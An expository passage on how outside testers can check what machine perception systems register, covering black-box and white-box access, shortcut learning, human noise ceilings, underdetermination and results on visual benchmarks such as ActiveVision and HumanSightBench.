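# Verifying what machine perception systems register without access to their internals

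## What is being checked and what the tester can reach

Machine perception is the field of computing that turns sensor data, such as images or sound, into something a person or another program can act on. A perception system is trained to do this. Given a photograph, for example, it might output a label, a box around an object, a written description or a command to a vehicle. Engineers give the system examples rather than writing its rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it (its weights) until its outputs mostly match the answers they want. The driver or radiologist who later relies on the system sees its outputs but usually nothing of what produced them. Checking such a system from outside means working out, from its inputs and outputs, what it took from the image.

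### Kinds of perception system

An image classifier puts a whole image into one category from a fixed list. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested typical classifiers, which take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and assign probabilities summing to one across 1,000 categories. The most probable category is the answer. Such a classifier must return a category even if the picture contains nothing on the list, and it sometimes does so with high confidence, because it was trained only to tell the listed categories apart.

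An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and score, so it can report two pedestrians and a bicycle in one street scene, or nothing at all. A vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in text. These answers are open-ended, so a tester has to reduce them to something countable to compare them with human answers. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, ran 45 vision models through tasks from older experiments on human perception. For the 30 models that answer in text, they used a fixed prompt with numbered options and a rule for reading the reply. The other 15 were encoders, which turn an image into a pattern of numbers (an internal representation) and don't give answers, so Athreya and Malladi had to work from the numbers. Outside testers of commercial products rarely have access to these internal representations.

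### Three questions

A system registers a feature of an image when information about that feature affects what the system does, whether or not the system experiences anything. Asking whether a system "sees" a stop sign combines three questions. Does the system use the image at all? Does it pick up the same things a person does? Does it do so in the same way, relying on the same cues, making the same errors, treating the same things as similar and ignoring the same changes?

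Even whether a system uses its input has to be tested, because a fluent answer doesn't prove that it does. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that neural networks can produce a plausible caption for an image without ever processing that image. A tester can remove or swap the image and measure how much the answer changes, which is the system's input dependence.

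Whether a system picks up the same things as a person usually depends on the ability being tested. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of visual tests for vision-language models, reports performance by ability. The share of items that every model in the comparison failed was 61.8% for counting and 24.6% for recognising contours. GPT-6 Astra scored higher overall than Qwen-3.8-Max but lower on colour perception, so the overall score is a poor guide for a buyer who needs a system to read the colour of a signal.

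Accuracy also doesn't show whether a system works the way a person does. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 object silhouettes that ten people had already tried to name, and 34 of the models were more accurate than the people. Only about four of those 34 shared errors with people as often as people did with one another, and the count is approximate because there were only 80 images. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reserves "human-level" for matching people's accuracy and "human-like" for matching their errors, uncertainty and spread of answers.

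Human-like perception is not always better. A hospital that wants to find the tumours its radiologists miss doesn't need a system that repeats their mistakes. The reason to check for human-like perception anyway is that people can anticipate the kinds of errors they might make themselves. Robbins gives the example of a hairless cat in *AI's vision problem*. A system that goes by shape might call it a tiger, whereas calling it an elephant suggests that the system went by skin texture.

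### One answer, five possible grounds

Suppose a vision-language model receives a photograph of a junction with the question "Which traffic sign is this?" and answers "stop sign". The answer may rest on the sign's octagonal shape, its red colour or its letters. It may also rest on the junction, where stop signs often stand, or largely on the wording of the question, which reveals that there is a traffic sign to name. These cues can lead to different answers when the sign is altered. Robbins notes that a driver still recognises a vandalised stop sign from its shape and surroundings, while a system that relies on pixel patterns may group it with billboards.

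To find out which ground carries the answer, the tester changes one thing in the original photograph, leaves the rest alone, and asks again.

| Change to the photograph | "Stop sign" gives way if it rests on | Pairs that the change separates |
|---|---|---|
| Repaint the sign blue | the colour | colour from octagon, letters, junction and wording |
| Paint over the letters | the letters | letters from octagon, junction and wording |
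| Paste the sign onto a kitchen wall | the junction | junction from octagon and wording |
| Trim the octagon to a circle | the octagon | octagon from wording |

Four changes cover all ten pairs. If the answer survives every one of them, the system may be relying on the wording of the question, or it may use several cues and need only one. Sending a blank image with the same question distinguishes these cases, because it removes the cues but keeps the wording. An answer that fails under every change is harder to interpret. The system may need all the cues together, or the edits may just have made the picture look strange. A plain classifier receives no question, but its list of categories can influence the answer in a similar way. For example, if "stop sign" is the only road sign on the list, the classifier will label many other signs as stop signs.

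A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answers on the test data but isn't what the tester meant to measure. To show how one arises, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. At least three rules would have passed that test: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other places, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on position. Varying the size of the shapes would similarly have shown whether a network was counting white pixels. All three rules give the same answers on pictures with the original layout, so testing on any number of them would not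 have shown which rule the network used.

Larger systems do this with real photographs. Networks that recognise cows on grassland fail on cows at the beach. One pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose of the test. Human drivers also use the junction as a clue to a stop sign, and it is a sound one, but a test of whether a system can read the sign has to remove the junction.

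### Levels of access

What a tester can do depends on how much access the system's owner gives. With final answers only, the tester can run test sets, edit images as in the table, and search by hand for failures. If the system also returns scores, the tester can detect a cue's influence even when the answer doesn't change. For example, if repainting the sign lowers the score for "stop sign" from 0.98 to 0.60, the colour mattered even though the answer stayed the same. Scores also make automatic search possible. Reznik and colleagues used a search program that generated 22 candidate images per round, collected the classifiers' scores for each, and shifted its next round towards the images that scored best, without any information about the classifiers' internals.

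Both arrangements are black-box access, meaning the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Authors define the boundary slightly differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies sampling probabilities, which a language model uses to choose its words, as "grey-box" information.

White-box access adds the weights, the internal representations and the gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, so the tester can calculate directly what would otherwise take many queries. The tester can also train the system further to see what else it can do. Casper and colleagues add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. This could be the most useful kind of access for the stop sign, because a tester with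 the training photographs could count how many of the stop signs in them were not at a junction.

Researchers disagree about how much black-box access is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum an auditor should accept, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit and works whatever the system's internal design. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that this minimum is not enough. There are too many possible inputs to cover, the tester cannot study the model separately from any filters around it, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. The two positions are compatible, and which one matters more depends on the question. Testing with a blank image and looking only at the final answers can reveal a lot about whether a system uses its input. It is much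 harder to show from outside that the system works as a person does, since different mechanisms can produce the same answers.

### Two senses of "opaque"

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of black box, functions that are proprietary and functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend. A system can be one kind without being the other. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) mentions a tool that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its owner keeps it secret, though its documentation suggests that a person could understand it. A neural network with published weights is open to inspection but too complicated to comprehend.

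A contract, a regulator or a court can end secrecy about a network but cannot make it comprehensible. The smallest of the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used to generate their images has 44.5 million weights, and anyone can inspect them without learning why it calls a picture a lion. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) observe that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how a network learns, and they suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible. Tools for reading internals exist, but they have limits. Rudin warns that a map of which part of an image mattered does not show the user what the network did with that part. So an outside tester who gains white-box access has more to work with but still has to do experiments.

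### The human reference

Two of the three questions compare the system with "a person", but people differ. Ying and colleagues cite The Dress, a photograph of a garment whose colour viewers disagree about sharply, even though anyone could measure its true colour. They also gave 117 people items from nine language benchmarks and found that the answers matched the official label only 69.7% of the time on average. Those items mostly concern social and moral judgement, where people can be expected to disagree more than they would over a traffic sign. Still, their recommendation to compare a system with the spread of human answers rather than a single label also applies to images.

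The procedure matters as much as the choice of participants. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* stresses that human participants tire and cannot set aside what they already know. An algorithm has neither problem. People also do worse when they glimpse a sign for a fraction of a second than when they can stare at it, while a network that processes each image in a single pass has no equivalent of looking longer.

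A supposed difference between people and machines can come entirely from details of the test procedure. In 2016 Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, human recognition fell by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while recognition by machine vision systems fell by only 0.14. The researchers concluded that people use features that the machines lack. But human failures had determined where the cropping stopped. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, repeated the procedure but let a network's failures determine where the cropping stopped. The network's recognition also dropped sharply, by 0.99, but at a different point in the cropping.

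Instructions can also make people look less capable than they are. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) used distorted voice commands that a speech recogniser accepted but that no listener in an earlier study could transcribe. In five experiments with 100 recruits each, listeners who could not easily write the messages down could still tell them from the same clips played backwards, complete familiar phrases and solve simple sums. These experiments tested hearing, but a driver who can't answer "What sign was that?" might likewise be able to answer "Was that a stop sign or a yield sign?"

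Even when the procedure is fair, disagreement among people limits how well any model can score. A model that gives one answer per image cannot agree with both of two people who gave different answers. The highest agreement it could reach is called the noise ceiling. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) uses a common method to estimate upper and lower bounds on this ceiling. The upper bound is how well the average of all participants' judgements predicts each participant's judgements. It is slightly inflated because the average includes that participant's own judgements. The lower bound is calculated the same way, but with that participant left out of the average.

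Reznik and colleagues show why a classifier's score should be judged against a ceiling set by how well people predict one another. Their 60 participants chose between two categories for images built to make classifiers disagree. On average, 17 classifiers that had played no part in building the images agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time. Two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so the classifiers were 14 points below the ceiling, compared with 33 points below perfect agreement. On images built to set a particular classifier against another, the four classifiers used to build the image set predicted individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

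The ceiling also depends on how many people rate each image. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a model with human ratings of how safe street scenes look. People disagreed so much that a single rating had a reliability *r* of 0.138, where 1 means perfect consistency. By the standard formula for pooled ratings, *k* ratings per image have a joint reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), and the ceiling on a model's correlation with them is the square root of that. With 7.4 ratings per image, the ceiling is about 0.74, so the model's correlation of 0.262 is a little over a third of the ceiling. Fifty ratings per image would raise the ceiling to about 0.94, even if people disagreed just as much.

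Disagreement among human raters puts a ceiling on a model's score, but a model can fall well short of that ceiling. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested how well vision-language models predict the emotions that pictures evoke in viewers. People agreed least about arousal, meaning how stirring a picture is. In one image set, the average arousal ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at only 0.69. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached at least 98% of the ceiling for joy, sadness and disgust, but only 56% to 68% for arousal.

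## Theory: what outward behaviour can establish

### Why matching answers leave the procedure open

Suppose a tester shows 3,000 street photographs to a sign-reading system and to a careful driver, and the two give the same answer every time. Their agreement doesn't prove that they work alike, because a finite body of evidence usually fits more than one explanation. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination.

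Seen from outside, a system is a rule that assigns an answer to every possible image. A test shows only the system's answers to the images in it, so the tester can't distinguish the system's rule from any other rule that gives the same answers to those images. For example, there are 512 black-and-white pictures of three by three pixels. If a tester has checked a yes-or-no system on 500 of them, 12 remain untested, and 2¹², or 4,096, different rules still fit the results. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels can take 256 to the power of 150,528 forms, so no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

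Most of the rules that fit the evidence are absurd, and no training procedure would produce them. The argument shows only which rules are possible, without establishing which are likely. But the network that sorted stars from moons by their position shows that ordinary rules can also pass the same test and then give different answers on new cases.

Even if two systems gave the same output for every possible input, their internal mechanisms could differ. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, borrow an example from Guest and Martin in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, though the two work in entirely different ways. Someone who only wants to know the time can ignore this difference until conditions change, such as when a flat battery stops the digital clock but not the mechanical one.

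### How far a clean run extends

Sampling gives a limited guarantee about images nobody has tried. Suppose the system and the human reference disagree on an unknown fraction *p* of the images the system will receive, and the tester draws *n* images independently from that same supply. The chance of finding no disagreements is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. If the tester finds none, the usual convention is to rule out any *p* for which that chance is below 5%. The largest *p* not ruled out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so this upper limit is about 3/*n*.

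If a test of 3,000 images finds no disagreements, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is 0.1% at 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one such test in twenty would find no disagreements. It doesn't mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of having a rate below 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still produce about 36 disagreements in 36,000 images, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million images with no disagreements.

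The images also have to be independent. If the 3,000 photographs are frames from 30 drives, neighbouring frames are nearly identical. In the worst case, the system behaves the same way throughout each drive, so the test amounts to 30 independent draws and the bound is just under 10%.

The guarantee fails when the images in use come from a different source than the test images. Suppose 2% of the images in use show snow and none of the test images did. The clean run gives no information about snow, so the system might disagree with people on all of the snowy images. The overall rate could then be as high as 2.1%, or about 755 disagreements in 36,000 images. Adding more snowless photographs to the test could never lower the bound below 2%.

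A change much smaller than snow can make a network fail. Funke and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, to tell drawings that contain a closed outline from drawings in which the outline has a gap. All the drawings had black lines on grey, with a main outline of three to nine straight segments and some stray lines as distractors. On new drawings of the same kind, the network was right 99.95% of the time, against 88.39% for people. They then altered the drawings in 15 ways without retraining the network. It still did well with extra segments and with most curved outlines, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed width or colour. People scored 90.52% when the lines were white instead of black.

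### Reading a human method into a machine

Funke and colleagues had expected this task to be hard for a network. Psychologists believe that people detect a closed outline partly by integrating the line over its whole length, whereas networks of this type seem to rely mainly on local detail. So when the network scored 99.95%, it was natural to infer that it had learned to detect closed outlines the way people do.

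To test whether the task required following a line around the picture, the experimenters trained another network, BagNet-33, which cannot do this because it only uses patches of 33 by 33 pixels. It still reached almost 90%. A map of how much each patch contributed showed that the network used short segments with a loose end. These indicated an open outline because the distractors in the training drawings had only long segments, a clue that a human designer would easily miss.

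BagNet-33's use of loose ends as a clue didn't establish that ResNet-50 used them too. When new distractors with shorter segments obscured this clue, BagNet-33 failed but ResNet-50 still did well. The experiments therefore count against ResNet-50 having a human-like grasp of closed outlines and against it relying heavily on loose ends, but what it did use remains unknown. Funke and colleagues add that ResNet-50's failures don't prove it lacked the concept of a closed outline.

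In 2018 Kim and colleagues tested networks on 23 visual puzzles, each of which requires finding the rule that sorts pictures into two groups. Networks of up to six layers could learn rules about position but not rules about whether two shapes were the same. A version with an attention mechanism could learn both. Kim and colleagues concluded that feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, is probably an important part of abstract visual reasoning.

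That result shows at most that such a mechanism is sufficient for the task. It would be necessary only if no system could do the task without it, and Funke and colleagues found a counterexample. ResNet-50, which only passes information forward, reached high accuracy on all 23 puzzles with 28,000 training images, far fewer than the million that Kim and colleagues had used. Neither experiment shows how people solve the puzzles. But anyone who claims that a system must have some human ability because it passed a test can check this by trying to pass the test with a system that lacks the ability, as BagNet-33 lacks any view of the whole outline.

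Shared mistakes aren't conclusive either. Watanabe and colleagues found that a network reproduced the rotating snakes illusion, in which a still picture seems to move. In people, as Funke and colleagues point out, the illusion depends on small eye movements or blinks, and the network has neither.

### Performance and competence

Differences in behaviour can mislead as well. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates what a system knows (its competence) from what it does in a given test (its performance). The distinction comes from linguistics, and developmental psychologists rely on it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they know more than their motor skills let them show.

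Some machine failures look strange only because the machine doesn't share a human limit. Adversarial examples are images altered, often very slightly, to make a model misread them. Some of the alterations are too small to change a single value on an ordinary display, so they never reach the viewer's eye. Yet researchers have taken people's failure to notice alterations as a sign that machines process images in a fundamentally different way. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and searched for alterations that still fooled them. An alteration that made these networks classify a cat as a dog had to add features that look doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog. Firestone thinks the limits of the eye account for part of the difference between people and machines, but doesn't expect them to explain every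 case.

In other cases, people would do what the machine does if they had to work under its limits. Some networks label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" with high confidence. A person would describe bars and swirls, but the network can only choose from its list. Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of list, and they picked the network's label more often than chance would predict. Beating chance is a weak test, and Funke and colleagues cite later work by Dujmović and colleagues in which the choice of images and labels strongly affected how similar people and machines appeared. A person who picks "crossword puzzle" from a bad list also knows that none of the labels fits well. A user would want the system to be able to signal that, so the lack of a "none of these" option is still a fault in the product even if it isn't a fault in the network's vision.

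Firestone's example of a difference that survives fair testing is the same-or-different puzzle. People and machines choose between the same two answers, and even ducklings manage a similar task. On one such puzzle, people needed six examples, while the best of Kim's networks couldn't beat chance after a million. This example has held up less well, because Funke and colleagues have a network that solves the puzzles, so networks can't be fundamentally unable to solve them. Firestone mentions this solution in a footnote and fairly calls it inefficient. People and networks still differ in how many examples they need, but people come to the experiment with a lifetime of visual experience.

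A comparison can also be unfair if it scores machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, which Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. People got roughly one in nine of the closed outlines wrong, which helps correct that inflated idea.

A radiology assistant that omits a danger under a narrow instruction has failed the patient, even if it would report the danger when asked openly. Shin (2026) found such omissions in several models in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*. Whether the system can detect the danger still matters for the repair. If it can, rewording the question may be enough; otherwise, the developer has to retrain or replace the system.

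### The dispute over benchmark matches

Bowers and colleagues apply the underdetermination argument to the research programme that uses deep neural networks to model human vision. Many vision scientists regard these networks as the best available models, largely because they score well on benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which rates a network by how well it predicts brain recordings and behaviour from people and monkeys. Bowers and colleagues object that these scores average over images that differ in many ways. One study behind Brain-Score used photographs and line drawings of the same kinds of object to isolate the role of shape, but the benchmark loses this information by averaging the two conditions.

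In a simulation, Dujmović and colleagues trained a network on photographs in which a small patch of pixels revealed the category. They placed the patches so that categories that produced similar activity in a monkey's visual cortex also had patches in nearby positions. The network learned to classify the photographs by their patches. Yet the pattern of similarities among its internal representations matched the monkey's about as well as that of a network trained on ordinary photographs.

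Dujmović and colleagues used the monkey data to position the patches, so their simulation proves that a high score can come from a completely alien method but doesn't show how often this happens. But in another simulation, described under judgements of similarity below, the best-fitting model was often the wrong one. Bowers and colleagues also report less contrived reasons for suspicion. Untrained networks, which can't identify anything, often predict brain activity fairly well. One network ranked in the top ten on one set of recordings from early visual cortex and outside the top 110 on another.

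The journal published a round of replies. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, concede that current networks fail many psychological tests but expect many of these failures to be temporary, since networks used to rely on texture and some now rely on shape much as people do. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report by contrast that the mismatch between the strategies of networks and people is getting worse as networks grow. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, would keep deep learning but shift the tasks towards understanding scenes and preparing skilled action. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value the networks as a general framework that can cover many psychological phenomena. Bowers and colleagues answered in *Clarifying status of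 DNNs as models of human vision* (2023) that they too expect networks to play an important role in modelling human vision.

Most of this exchange is about whether networks can become good models of people. None of these replies justifies inferring a shared mechanism from a high score, as an outside tester would have to do. The point about temporary failures does matter to a tester. If a network's reliance on texture can disappear with the next version, so can any other property someone has established, good or bad, and the tests have to be run again.

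### Is agreement in use enough?

A buyer might reply that if the sign reader agrees with careful drivers on every sign it will encounter, it doesn't matter how it does so, just as passengers can rely on a station clock without inspecting its mechanism.

When the range of use is stable and the tester can sample from it, the 3/*n* bound limits the rate of disagreement without any theory of how the system works inside. A system that worked exactly as people do wouldn't guarantee more, because it would repeat their mistakes.

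Roads change and cameras get dirty, so a sample of last year's images can't show how often the system will misread the signs it is going to meet. The disagreement rate is also the same whether the system misreads 36 parking notices or 36 stop signs. Rare hazards may be missing from the sample. If a child on the road appears in one image out of 100,000, a random test of 3,000 images has about a 3% chance of including at least one such image.

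When two rules rarely disagree, a chosen image can distinguish them far more efficiently than random ones. If a rule based on colour and a rule based on shape give different answers to one road sign in 1,000, a tester who samples at random needs about 3,000 signs for a 95% chance of finding one that separates them. A single stop sign repainted blue would separate them immediately. Bowers and colleagues ask for tests of this kind, which they call "severe", meaning that a model will very probably fail them if it is wrong in the respect under study.

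A psychologist who uses a network to explain human vision needs more from behavioural tests than a buyer does, because the explanation requires the network and human vision to share a mechanism. A buyer only needs to know which changes in the world will change the system's answers, and experiments on cues can establish much of that even if the mechanism stays unclear.

### Do capable systems converge?

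Under the underdetermination argument, every rule that fits the results remains possible, but training may eliminate nearly all of them. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, systems with enough capacity and data all end up representing the world in the same way, whatever their design and whether they learn from pictures or text, because there is only one world to represent. If the hypothesis is right, a tester could infer quite a lot about a system's internals just from knowing that it is very capable.

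Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that this claim is premature. An *Umwelt* is the part of the world that a particular organism can sense and use. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet, which helps it find flowers, but doesn't see red. They propose that two systems come to represent things alike to the extent that they share constraints such as sensors, training data, goals and resources. On this account, today's networks resemble each other and the human brain because people took the photographs, named the categories and designed the networks. They accept that some representations may be common to all animals (sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle), but they attribute these to overlapping needs.

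On the convergence view, the remaining differences between systems are random error, which should shrink as systems improve. A tester could average out much of this error by consulting several good systems, and a result for one system would largely hold for others. On the Umwelt view, the differences are systematic and needn't shrink. Two systems with similar training data may miss the same things, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. The tester should therefore test hardest where the system's situation differs from a human's, such as when its camera sits at bumper height or it sees views that photographers rarely choose.

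The evidence at present leans towards the Umwelt view. Bosch and colleagues point out that many networks prefer texture over shape, that better performance didn't bring a better match with the brain in some studies, and that scores rarely reach the noise ceiling. The trend that Linsley and Serre report also counts against convergence. Bosch and colleagues also cite differences between networks that start training from different random weights, but this evidence is weaker. Random weights don't reflect any environment or goal, so these differences look more like the noise that the convergence view predicts. The most telling experiment would be to train networks on data and goals far removed from human ones and see whether they still align with people. Bosch and colleagues call for this because most existing studies have stayed close to human material.

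Even complete convergence wouldn't lead machines to make the same mistakes as people. Under the hypothesis, systems converge on an accurate representation of the world, and human vision presumably falls short of that too. A system that came closer to it than people do would stop making people's mistakes. This would fit the silhouette test by Athreya and Malladi, in which few of the models that were more accurate than people also shared their errors.

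## Benchmarks of visual tasks that people find easy

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for scoring the replies. An outsider needs only black-box access to run one, and can put the same questions to products from different companies. If the questions are university exam problems with diagrams, a wrong answer could come from poor vision or from missing knowledge. Questions that most adults find easy, such as counting the eggs in a tray, largely rule out missing knowledge as the cause.

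### Building and scoring the questions

A candidate question for *HumanSightBench* has to pass five checks. Its wording must be clear, including about whether an object cut off by the edge of the picture counts. It must have a single correct answer, and the image alone must justify that answer. Three adults who haven't seen any model's answers then try the question. They have 60 seconds and may zoom in but not edit the picture, and normally all three must give the verified answer. The last check is whether someone could answer the question from the text alone, in which case it is dropped or rewritten. After these checks, *HumanSightBench* removes questions that models have already mastered.

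To build the 388-question BabyVision benchmark, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026, *Baby Vision*) started with textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development, chose about 100 sample images, and searched the web for similar ones. Two experts had to agree on each answer and the reasoning behind it. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected questions about what a scene implies without showing it, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Their reviewers accepted 522 of 3,466 questions. Most of the rejected questions failed in the first round, usually because the picture already showed the answer or because people could reasonably disagree about it.

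*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes the ActiveVision benchmark. A program drew each problem, such as a tangle of closed loops, so the right answer followed from the drawing. An image generator then turned the drawing into a realistic scene, such as ropes lying on driftwood. The generator could have added or lost a loop, making the official answer wrong. But three people who worked through all 85 problems matched the official answers 96.1% of the time on average, so this can't have happened often.

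Scoring rules also differ. *HumanSightBench* gives each model three tries at a question and counts it as solved if any try is right. A model may have answered a solved question correctly once, twice or all three times, so its accuracy per try lies between a third of the published score and the full score. Accuracy per try is more relevant when a system gets only one try, as when a car reads a road sign. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6%, so its accuracy per try was between 21.9% and 65.6%.

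| Benchmark | Questions | Human score | Best model without tools | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, from Chen and colleagues | 388 | 94.1% (16 adults) | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | average over three tries |
| ActiveVision, from Zhang and colleagues | 85 | 96.1% (3 adults) | 10.6% (GPT-5.5) | one try, exact match |
| *HumanSightBench* | 2,876 | none published | 65.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | any of three tries |
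| Humanity's Sixth Sense, from Guo and colleagues | 522 | 93.1% (20 annotators) | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | average over three tries, every required point present |

### ActiveVision and its predecessors

Benchmarks of this kind go out of date quickly. In 2024, BLINK turned classic computer-vision problems into questions on which people scored 95.7%. MMVP used images that people could easily tell apart but models could not, and *Vision language models are blind* introduced BlindTest, with questions so simple that a sighted person should never miss them. By 2026, Zhang and colleagues described MMVP as largely saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the top for it to separate them. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent systems on benchmarks including BLINK and BlindTest, but it reports scores by ability and gives no separate figure for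 either.

ActiveVision requires looking at a picture repeatedly, which the older tests mostly did not. Its 17 tasks involve scanning a whole scene, following a path or comparing details in different places. In one, the viewer has to follow a rope through every crossing and list the labelled points along it. Shapes and positions are random, so a short description of the picture wouldn't contain the answer. People needed about 34 seconds per problem.

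The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 problems and none on 11 of the 17 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved three. GPT-5.5 solved its nine at the highest reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model works through before it answers. At the lowest setting, it solved two, the same number as when it received the questions without the pictures. The highest setting cost nearly a hundred times as much per problem as the lowest.

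With only 85 problems, these scores are imprecise. If the problems are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 6% to 19% for GPT-5.5, which scored 10.6%, and about 1% to 10% for Fable 5, which scored 3.5%. The intervals overlap, so the test doesn't establish which model is better, though both clearly scored far below the three people. Scores for single tasks are even less precise because each task has only five problems. A zero on one task doesn't prove that a model can't do it, since a model with a 45% chance of solving each problem would miss all five about one time in twenty.

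Zhang and colleagues ran the ActiveVision tests before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28% of the 25 line-tracing questions in *HumanSightBench*, and GPT-6 Astra solved 84%. These questions differ from ActiveVision's and are scored more generously, but an improvement that large is a reason to rerun ActiveVision before applying its results to newer models.

Some products can also write and run their own image-processing code. Zhang and colleagues tested three such agents on the same problems, and they solved 24.7%, 37.6% and 50.6% of them. The agents did best at comparing shapes, where code can cut out a template and measure it. They still found it hard to follow paths, solving 1, 3 and 10 of 25 problems. Each problem took the agents 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63.

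The code often failed on realistic textures. In one problem, an agent had to count the enclosed areas in a net of beads and strands on cobblestones. In a connected net, this equals the number of strands minus the number of beads, plus one. The agent's code found 67 strands and 56 beads instead of 77 and 68, so the agent answered 12 instead of 10. In a hedge maze, another agent's code classified a shadowed hedge as a path. The agent inspected its marked-up picture and accepted the route, although a person could have seen the error at a glance.

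### One system on 55 benchmarks

ActiveVision concentrates on a known weakness, so it can't show how well a system sees in general. Rasheed and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and five other systems more widely, on 55 existing benchmarks that they sorted into 34 abilities. The human scores below come from the benchmarks themselves.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1 | 98.0 |
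| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or several views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of the six systems in every row. On material like this, users could expect roughly human accuracy when they need printed text read aloud, but not when they need objects identified or counted. Untrained people don't find the microscopy and pathology task easy, and its score is a macro-F1 rather than a percentage of correct answers. For each type of cell nucleus, this measure combines the share of a system's reported nuclei that are right with the share of real ones it finds. It then averages the results across types, so that rare types count as much as common ones. Rasheed and colleagues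 observed that systems could often locate a nucleus but not say what type it was. Even a specialised program scored only 57.1.

### What the human scores can support

The human scores come from different benchmarks, so each row of the table compares GPT-6 Astra with different people, who may have had different instructions. Elsewhere in the same study, the human score for questions about medical images is only 45.5, against 86.0 for GPT-6 Astra. That low score probably depends more on who took the test and how much medicine they knew than on how well people see.

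The choice of human participants matters less when the gap between people and the system is large. ActiveVision's three participants scored between 94.1% and 97.6%. They don't represent the whole population, but no plausible choice of three other adults would bring people down to the system's 10.6%. GPT-6 Astra's lead of 0.2 points in two-dimensional spatial reasoning could easily disappear with another group of participants, so it shows at most that the system and people scored about the same.

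Guo and colleagues had 20 annotators but collected only one human answer for each of their 522 questions. That is enough to estimate the average human score on the benchmark, but not how many people would get a particular question right. *HumanSightBench* doesn't publish a human score. It kept a question only if its reviewers answered correctly, so their score on the final set would be close to 100%.

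BabyVision's comparison with children is the weakest of these. Chen and colleagues gave 20 questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children from a single school in each age group. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, a difference of four questions. The three-year-olds scored below Gemini, which missed at least a fifth of the questions, so the results don't support the paper's claim that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks effortlessly. The adult average of 94.1% is much firmer, because 16 adults answered all 388 questions.

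### Why the counting scores differ

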